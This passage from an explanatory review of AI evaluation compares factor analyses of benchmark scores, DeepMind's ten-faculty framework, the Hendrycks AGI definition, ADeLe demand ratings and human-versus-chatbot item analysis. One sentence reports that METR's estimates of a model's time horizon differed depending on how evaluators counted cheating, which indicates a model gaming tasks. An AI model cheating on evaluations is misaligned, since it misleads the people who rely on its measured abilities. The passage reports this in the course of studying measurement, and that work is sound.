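The general and specific abilities are uncorrelated by definition. This solves most of the rotation problem, because each benchmark anchors its own specific ability. It also means that the axes follow the benchmarks because the researchers chose to define them that way.

A good fit alone would not have justified the choice of model. A more flexible version, which let the specific abilities correlate, fitted the data slightly better. But on answers not used to fit it, it had only a 0.77 chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, compared with 0.95 for the simpler version. A model with six uncorrelated abilities and no general one also reached 0.95, though it fitted the correlations between questions worse. Flexible structures also fitted well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, so a benchmark's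 name is only a rough guide to which questions belong together.

The researchers then estimated how each ability changes with model size, controlling for the type of training and who submitted the model. In the table, a reliability near 1 means the slope was about the same whichever sample of questions they used.

| Ability | Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
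| General | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Specific to MATH (hardest problems) | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Specific to GPQA (graduate science) | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Specific to MuSR (reasoning over long texts) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Specific to BBH (varied hard tasks) | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Specific to IFEval (following instructions) | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Once general ability is removed, only the MMLU-Pro ability clearly grows with size. Hardy and colleagues conclude that knowledge benefits from scale beyond the general improvement, while complex reasoning gains little. They also describe a small decline with size on MuSR in the text, but the slope in their table is 0.04 with almost no reliability, which supports neither a decline nor a rise.

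Larger models get better at GPQA because GPQA scores depend partly on general ability, which rises steeply with size. The slope of 0.07 for the GPQA-specific ability means only that larger models improve on GPQA about as much as their general ability would predict. GPQA also requires specialist knowledge, so if knowledge of every kind grew with size, the GPQA-specific ability might be expected to grow too. The extra growth on MMLU-Pro may come from the broad recall that MMLU-Pro rewards.

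Training was more clearly related to the ability specific to IFEval. Models with the leaderboard's label for instruction tuning were 1.82 units higher on it, with a reliability of 0.99, and 1.03 units lower on the MuSR ability, with a reliability of 0.47. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may impair flexible reasoning. However, this training was not assigned at random, and models labelled as chat models, a group that overlaps with the first, were 0.84 units lower on the IFEval ability. The data are consistent with the idea that developers can change instruction following without changing a model's size, but they are poor evidence of how much a particular kind of training weakens other abilities.

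The same leaderboard supplied the models in the thesis by Kearns, whose 19 tasks all come from BBH, one of its six benchmarks. The thesis is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis mistakes a model's size for an ability. The proposed remedy, a "structured capabilities model", lets each ability depend on size:

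ability = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

Here w differs for each ability. Kearns also converts the scores to straighten the S-shaped curve, and reports that several comparable factors then replace the one dominant factor.

| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 72% | 16% |
| Converted | No | 41% | 37% |
| Converted | Yes | 41% | 36% |

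The percentages are shares of the variance that the tasks have in common. Kearns takes the change from the first row to the last as a sign that size created the illusion of a dominant factor. But the middle row is almost identical to the last, so the split appeared when the scores were converted, and adding size changed almost nothing. In Zhu's data, a similar conversion made the largest factor larger instead.

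Such percentages also depend on the choice of axes. Suppose K and R vary equally across models and correlate at 0.8. On those axes, each accounts for half of the variance. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the general level accounts for 90% and the tilt for 10%. Two factors that account for 41% and 36% of the variance are therefore compatible with a strong general ability if the factors can correlate, as they can in Kearns's model.

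Kearns also used the abilities to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The structured model did better than a method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, and its average error was 1.16 instead of 1.47. The difference in average error was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task.

One factor has its highest loadings on simple counting and parsing, and another on tasks that require interpreting meaning, such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes. A third loads mainly on tasks where the model must carry a state through many steps, such as tracking objects as people swap them. Of all the axes in these studies, this third factor comes closest to search depth. But it appears mostly in the largest models, so it might partly reflect that these were the hardest tasks.

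### Eight factors from 44 benchmarks

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested fewer models on a wider range of benchmarks. They ran 60 models on 44 benchmarks themselves, so their table of scores has no gaps. The newest model they name is from March 2025, the oldest are early instruction-tuned models such as T0, and the open models have at most 27 billion parameters. Factor analysis with varimax rotation produced eight factors. To name each factor, the researchers gave language models the benchmarks with the highest loadings and edited the names they generated.

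| Factor | Typical benchmarks | Usual form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| General language understanding | paraphrase, sentiment | choosing a label |
| Entailment and bias | QNLI, RTE | choosing a label |
| Long documents | CoQA, XSum | writing text |
| Truthful instruction following | TruthfulQA | writing text |
| Specialist knowledge | BoolQ, MedQA | mixed |
| Social and ethical judgement | CivilComments | choosing a label |
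| Precision | SQuALITY, MATH | writing text |
| Graduate-level reasoning | GPQA | mixed |

Six of the eight factors mostly group benchmarks with the same answer format. Maimon and colleagues also report that difficulty often affects the grouping more than subject does. Easy tests from different fields fall into the first factor because most models do well on all of them, while hard tests on which models' scores vary widely have their own factors.

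The factor names can suggest more than the loadings support. MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, has its highest loading (0.64) on "entailment and bias". The highest loading on "social and ethical judgement" is 0.38, so that factor explains at most about 14% (0.38²) of the variation in any benchmark.

The eight factors depend little on any single benchmark or on which models are included. Removing any one benchmark rotated the axes by at most 2.4 degrees, and removing 30% of the models rotated them by less than 14 degrees. Extracting six or seven factors instead of eight rotated the axes much more, by 43 to 60 degrees, so both the number of abilities and which ones appear depend on how many factors the researchers choose to extract.

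It also fits newer models less well. Using factors from the 48 earlier models, Maimon and colleagues reconstructed those models' scores with an average error of 0.10, but the newer models' scores with an error between 0.32 and 0.42. They see the newer models as moving within the same set of abilities, but an error three to four times as large could equally mean that the set has begun to change.

Only the instruction-following factor correlated with model size (0.72), although in *AI Cartography* the general ability depends mainly on size. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Maimon and colleagues had few large models, and their 60 models came from 24 families trained in very different ways. Differences in training could easily have outweighed differences in size.

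An analysis of whole benchmarks can't show whether two questions in the same benchmark require different abilities. BenchMIRT, a method from the research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional item response theory to single questions as well as tasks. It infers the abilities from the pattern of many models' answers and estimates which ones matter most for getting each question right, so nobody has to rate beforehand what each question demands. Ai2 had earlier used one-dimensional item response theory to find the questions that best distinguish strong models from weak ones. BenchMIRT also allows for questions that distinguish models in one ability but not in another.

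### How the axes compare with the six dimensions

None of these studies set out to find the six dimensions, and few of their axes resemble them.

| Dimension | Closest axis | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | none | the scores leave out how long an answer took |
| Search | Kearns's factor for tasks with many steps | may reflect difficulty |
| Information | the ability specific to MMLU-Pro; specialist knowledge | mixes recall with using what is recalled |
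| Creativity | none | no axis is defined by tests of originality |
| Insight | fluid intelligence | the puzzles also require search and vision |
| Judgement of what is wanted | the ability specific to IFEval | tests the literal wording of a request |

Most of the axes correspond to a test's subject (science), its answer format (choosing a label) or the period when researchers used it (legacy question answering), while the agentic axis corresponds to a type of work. A model that repairs software over several hours has to find information, keep it available, search for a solution and work out what the user meant, so agentic ability could involve at least four of the dimensions.

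This is to be expected from ordinary benchmarks, because their makers choose a subject and a format and then collect questions. Two science exams have more in common with each other than either has with a coding task, and the statistics reflect that. Finding no axis for insight or creativity is very weak evidence about whether models differ in them.

### Abilities that no test varied

A table of final scores can reveal a separate ability only if its weight relative to the other abilities varies between tests. Suppose every benchmark score adds a model's information and search abilities, with information counting twice as much. Model P has 3 units of information and 1 of search, while model Q has 2 and 3. Both score 7 on every benchmark, so the table can't show that their abilities differ.

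| Benchmark | Loading on information | Loading on search | Total for P | Total for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exam | 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Harder exam | 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Hardest exam | 6 | 3 | 21 | 21 |

P and Q have the same expected score on all three benchmarks, although Q searches three times as well. Adding a thousand benchmarks with loadings in the same proportions, or a thousand models, would not separate them. Adding one benchmark with loadings of 1 and 2 would, because P's total on it is 5 and Q's is 8.

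An analysis can also miss an ability entirely. If no test has a time limit, speed has a loading of zero on every test and drops out of the formula. If every model in the sample has the same level of some ability, that ability adds the same amount to every model's result on a given benchmark, so the analysis treats it as part of the benchmark's difficulty. An analysis that finds four abilities therefore can't show how many others there may be.

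The Policy Lab's data include scores for the same model at several effort settings, but its analysis doesn't make full use of them. It assumes only that each setting is related to the release it belongs to. If the analysis also held a model's stored knowledge constant across settings, any difference between their scores would have to come from something else, mainly search.

Experimenters can create the variation themselves by changing the test. If they give every model the documents it needs for the easy exam, knowing the facts beforehand matters much less, and the exam's loading on information falls towards zero. P and Q tied on the original exam, but Q would score higher on this one because it searches better.

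## Tests built to isolate one ability

Supplying documents makes an existing test depend less on knowledge. A test designer can also try to isolate one ability from the start, by writing tasks that depend heavily on it and as little as possible on any other.

Psychologists have tests that isolate one ability in people. In one common test, an examiner reads out seven digits and asks for them in reverse order. Almost everyone knows the digits and understands the request, so the result depends mainly on how much a person can hold and rearrange in mind. A language model given the same digits in writing still has them in its input while it answers, so it will probably get a perfect score, but this isn't evidence of a good memory. Designers of such tests for AI therefore have to show that a task isolates one ability, and that it is the same ability the task isolates in people.

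### Ten faculties and a human baseline

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's plan for such a set of tests. AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely means AI that can do all the mental work people can do. The plan divides human thinking into ten faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text |
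| Generation | producing text, speech and actions |
| Attention | focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | acquiring new knowledge and skills |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | planning, resisting habits, switching between ways of thinking |
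| Problem solving | finding solutions to problems in a particular field |
| Social cognition | interpreting other people and responding appropriately |

The last two combine the other eight. All ten describe what a system can accomplish, however it does so.

Each task should target one ability, and its designers should keep it private, because a system that saw the solution in training could succeed without that ability. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Each ability also needs tasks in several formats, or a score might partly measure skill at one format, such as multiple choice. Six of Maimon and colleagues' eight factors mostly grouped benchmarks with the same form of answer.

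A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. A system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of these people it outperforms.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but the system may match far fewer people on all ten at once. If the faculties varied independently, a system exactly at every median would match only one person in 1,024 on all ten. But human test scores correlate at about 0.5. If every pair of faculties did so and the scores followed bell curves, the system would match one person in 11. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match at least 90% of people on all of them, because at most 1% could beat it on each faculty, and so at most 10%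 could beat it on one or more.

The DeepMind plan includes profiles of three hypothetical systems but no scores for real ones. The researchers see large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public.

Faculties are also hard to isolate. A question about a historical date tests memory if the system answers unaided, but search skills if it can look the date up. The researchers still prefer to test whole systems with their built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. A faculty score can then depend on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 did.

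Even the eight basic faculties overlap. Despite its name, working memory appears under executive functions, because it requires memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

### Three things outside the ten

Burnell and colleagues consider processing speed important but don't count it among the ten faculties. A self-driving car has to notice a hazard in time, and a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed is partly cognitive, since a good strategy gets to the answer sooner, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. The researchers therefore recommend measuring response times across all the tasks instead of treating speed as a separate faculty, even though it is easy to isolate.

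The framework leaves out propensities, such as willingness to take risks, because covering them fully would take a separate study. But propensities still affect the scores. For example, METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed only in how the evaluators counted cheating.

Creativity is hard to test objectively because what counts as a good answer is subjective and differs between fields. Novelty and quality might also be features of intelligent behaviour in general. The framework therefore covers some of creativity's ingredients, such as knowledge, problem solving and cognitive flexibility, which includes producing a wide variety of ideas.

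Good scores on separate tests of the abilities involved in creativity don't guarantee creative answers. Someone could list many unusual uses for a brick in one test and judge usefulness well in another, yet never come up with a use that is both unusual and useful.

### A definition based on human abilities

The DeepMind list draws on several branches of psychology and neuroscience. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors proposed a definition of AGI adapted from a single theory of human abilities, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory.

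Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which consists of what they have learned. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, such as visual processing and processing speed. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores and arranged human abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling, are at the bottom, the broad abilities are in the middle, and general intelligence is at the top.

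The theory summarises how people differ. It groups two narrow abilities under the same broad ability if people who are good at the first tend to be good at the second.

Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for this in ten areas worth 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

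A total score lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in the tenth scores 90%, even if it can't remember anything from one day to the next. In the DeepMind framework, high scores elsewhere would not offset that serious weakness. Burnell and colleagues also object that earlier efforts, among which they mention the Hendrycks definition, don't cover all of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

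Applying a theory of human abilities to models can mislead, and speed is an example. Speed makes sense as a human ability because people can't switch to faster brains, so those who are fast on one test tend to be fast on others. But a company can make the same model faster by running it on faster chips.

### Rating what each question demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start from existing questions. They accept that most questions require several abilities, and they use a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") to rate how much of each ability a question demands. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

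The 18 scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, and understanding other minds. Five cover branches of knowledge. The remaining two, atypicality and volume, cover other things that make a question hard.

In a well-known psychology puzzle, Sally leaves her marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

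A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all 18 scales, following a written guide with three example questions for each level. The researchers checked how well its ratings agreed with people's.

The next step is to give a model all the questions and plot its success against the demand on each scale. The invented figures below are for logical reasoning.

| Demand for logic | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
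|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 96% | 88% | 62% | 31% | 9% |

The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, here about 3.4. The scale is fixed, so testing other models doesn't change this level. The abilities in a factor analysis, by contrast, depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include.

Other demands can still distort the curve. Suppose half of the level-4 questions also require specialist biology, and the model gets 12% of those right but 50% of the rest. These average to the 31% in the table. Using only the questions without biology would raise the estimate of its logical ability from 3.4 to 4, although the model hasn't changed. An analyst therefore has to choose questions whose main difficulty is logic, or adjust for the other demands.

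The two extra scales, atypicality and volume, deal with further distortions. Atypicality is low for common kinds of question, which a model may have memorised. Volume is high when a question bundles many small tasks. Ten easy additions, for example, give a model ten chances to make a mistake. A 19th rating, from 0 to 100, records how hard the answer is to guess, so that multiple-choice and open-ended questions can be compared.

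### What the ratings predict

The simplest prediction compares the model's level on each ability with the level the question demands. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its level on the second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. This comparison is non-compensatory, meaning that the model's surplus on the third ability doesn't make up for its shortfall on the second.

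For better predictions, they trained a small program on a model's past successes and failures, with the ratings as input. It predicted success on individual questions better than both fine-tuned language models and programs that used the questions' embeddings. Its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks it had not been trained on.

An average score can't show how a model's chance of answering correctly changes with the question's difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, and using that score as a prediction would give it a 79.8% chance on every question, easy or very hard.

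The predictions are good evidence that the ratings capture what makes questions hard for models. They don't by themselves show that there are 18 separate abilities, because ratings that all reflected general difficulty would also predict success. But the ratings correlate only moderately with one another, so the questions combine the demands in different proportions. The invented benchmarks for models P and Q lacked that variation.

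These correlations describe the questions, not the models. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models, which can differ in at most 14 independent directions, so no analysis of the models' profiles could show that all 18 abilities vary independently.

The profiles do show that different abilities respond to different changes. Larger models reached higher levels on the knowledge scales, where size was the main influence. Models that reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, were stronger in logical and quantitative reasoning, in learning and abstraction, and in understanding other minds.

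The result for size agrees with Hardy and colleagues' finding about broad knowledge. The two studies used very different methods, which makes the result more convincing.

The evidence about long reasoning is weaker, because reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training. The gain in understanding other minds, which surprised the researchers, might come partly from better logic. To solve the marble puzzle, a model must track who saw what. If harder social questions also require more logic, a model that improves only in logic will seem to understand people better.

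Researchers can also use ADeLe to check a benchmark's construct validity. For example, a benchmark of logical reasoning should contain enough questions at each level of demand for logic, and those questions should demand little of other abilities. Many of the benchmarks Zhou and colleagues examined failed at least one of these checks.

### Learning from what breaks

Neuropsychologists study separate abilities through patients who have lost one and kept another. Burnell and colleagues mention that people's ability to learn skills can be separated from their ability to learn facts. For example, some people with amnesia get better at a new skill through practice but can't retain new facts.

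*Benchmark Profiling*, a paper from the 2025 EMNLP conference on language processing, describes a similar approach for models. The researchers chose ten abilities and, in each of three models, identified the parameters that mattered most for each ability. They then disabled one group of parameters at a time and measured how much the model's score fell on each of ten common benchmarks. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and benchmarks with similar labels often depended on different mixtures. Disabling an ability that was irrelevant to a task could raise the score.

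When disabling the parameters linked to reasoning lowers a model's score, the drop should be compared with the drop from disabling an equal number of random parameters. Suppose a model scores 80% on a benchmark, 60% with the reasoning parameters disabled, and 75% with the random ones disabled. Only 15 of the 20 lost points are then specific to the parameters linked to reasoning. Those parameters may also do other work, such as parsing long sentences, so the 15 points may not measure reasoning alone.

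Like an intervention experiment, this method changes one model, so it doesn't show how abilities vary between models. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading models.

Other researchers have adapted tests that neuropsychologists give to patients. In one well-known test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour, and learns only whether each choice is right. The examiner then changes the rule without warning. People with certain brain injuries keep using the old rule long after it has stopped working, although they understand the instructions.

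*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* introduces NeuroCognition, a benchmark that uses adapted tests to target basic cognitive abilities. The researchers justify it with a factor analysis of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on a single factor, so that factor accounted for at least 58% of the variance in each. They conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

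A test of something distinct should correlate less with that factor, but so will a bad test. Random error lowers a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.9 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.60. Anyone who claims to have isolated a new ability must therefore also show that the test gives consistent results. Testing the ability in two different formats helps too. A multiple-choice test of planning and an open-ended one should correlate more with each other than either does with an attention test in its own format.

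### Whether human tests carry over

Tests made for people come with evidence about what they measure, but that evidence also comes from people. *Position* (2025) argues against using human tests on AI for two reasons. First, a language model does not belong to the population on which the test was calibrated, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. A question that is hard for those adults may be easy for a model, and a test that reflects reasoning in them may reflect something else in a model. Second, the ability may not exist in the same form in a model, since human abilities develop in a body and a society.

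The paper concludes that researchers must revalidate a human test before using it on models. This is a reason to doubt such tests when they are used on models, but it doesn't show that any particular test fails. Researchers can investigate a test by checking whether its individual questions work the same way for people and models.

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, did this with a method that examiners use to find questions that are unfair to a group. A mathematics question with difficult wording, for example, may disadvantage people who are still learning the language. Comparing the groups' average scores isn't enough, because one group may simply be better at the subject. The method instead compares people from different groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. If P is the chance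 of a correct answer,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

Here R is the score on all the other questions, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the question works the same way for both groups. The coefficient β₂ measures an advantage that is the same at every level of ability, and β₃ measures one that changes with ability.

The researchers used a chemistry test that 931 school students had taken and a mathematics test from a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of three companies, took each test 20 times. The table shows six of the ten chemistry questions that the method flagged.

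| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | What it required, according to two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% | interpreting incomplete diagrams of particles |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | a calculation with several steps, careful reading |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | noticing what the wording implied about gas volumes |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | tracking a solution through several stages |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment |
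| 19 | 37% | 80% | following rules to assign oxidation states |

The students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but these similar scores didn't mean the two groups had equal abilities. Across the 22 chemistry questions, the correlation between the students' success rates and the chatbots' was about −0.07, so on this test the questions that were hard for students were generally not the ones that were hard for chatbots. With so few questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4.

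The reasons for the differences are less certain. The experts knew which group had done better on each question before they explained why, and they examined only flagged questions. They attributed the chatbots' failure on question 14 partly to its many steps, yet the chatbots did very well on question 16, which also has several steps. The format may also have affected the results. Each chatbot received the whole test as one file and had to return a list of answers, which may have made it less likely to work through each question.

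Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. The method rarely flagged questions that distinguished strong students from weak ones. However, the 60 students were all different test takers, while the chatbots' 120 answer sheets came from only six models. Copying six students' answers 20 times each would have been a fairer comparison and would probably have caused more false alarms. The differences are therefore good evidence about these six chatbots but weak evidence about chatbots in general.

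The study also applied an older statistical method. On all 20 questions that both methods flagged, the older method gave the opposite result about which group had the advantage. On the chemistry test, its results also contradicted the raw scores on every question it flagged. The apparent disagreement between the methods is most likely due to reversed labels.

The mismatch seems to vary by subject. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compares 18 models with people on multiple-choice questions in reading, US history and economics. The models' answers resembled people's most closely in reading, but the correlations were not very strong overall. The paper advises against using models in place of students to try out new exam questions.

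Personality questionnaires work less well on models. When people answer them, the questions fall into five groups, known as the Big Five traits, which include conscientiousness. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that in models' answers, four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. This shows that a human test can produce a neat profile of a model without measuring the traits named in it. It doesn't show that ability tests fail in the same way, because these questionnaires measure propensities.

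ADeLe has a milder form of the same problem, because its guides describe what a question demands in terms that people understand. If a diagram is easy for people but hard for a model, a rating based on human intuition may be too low. ADeLe has successfully predicted models' answers, which suggests that many of its ratings apply to models too. The DeepMind plan has no such evidence yet, and its comparison with human percentiles assumes that people and systems use the same faculty to do a task.

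### Where the six dimensions fit

The table shows the closest match for each of the six dimensions in the three broadest instruments.

| Dimension | DeepMind framework | Hendrycks definition | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | outside the ten, but recorded | speed | none |
| Search | planning, reasoning | on-the-spot reasoning | logical and quantitative reasoning |
| Information | memory, learning | general knowledge, memory | five knowledge scales |
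| Creativity | outside the ten, some ingredients covered | fluency of ideas, under memory retrieval | none |
| Insight | part of problem solving | none | learning and abstraction, in part |
| Judgement of what is wanted | social cognition | understanding other minds, under reasoning | understanding other minds |

Information has the best coverage. ADeLe has no scale for speed because Zhou and colleagues consider processing speed, like working memory, a human category that reveals little about AI systems.

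Several tests partly measure search, but none separates breadth, depth and selection. ADeLe's volume scale measures something close to depth, but not depth itself. Ten separate additions have high volume, while a ten-step proof has depth because each step depends on the one before. Errors accumulate in both, but a wrong step can make all the later ones useless only in the proof.

Tests of understanding other minds measure only part of the ability to judge what someone wants. In the marble puzzle, the test-taker gets all the relevant facts and is asked directly what Sally believes. The doctor seeing the man with the swollen calf has to think of the question herself, because he never mentions that he is worried about his flight and nobody asks her what he has in mind. A model could therefore solve every marble puzzle and still answer only the man's question about his leg.

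Insight has no scale of its own in any of the three. The DeepMind framework treats representing a problem as one part of solving it, along with retrieving knowledge, setting sub-goals and carrying out a plan, so a score for problem solving combines them all. ADeLe could include a scale for how much a question requires a new way of seeing it, but it gives each question a single rating for all solvers. The mutilated chessboard problem would need a high rating for a solver who has never seen it and zero for one who remembers the colours.
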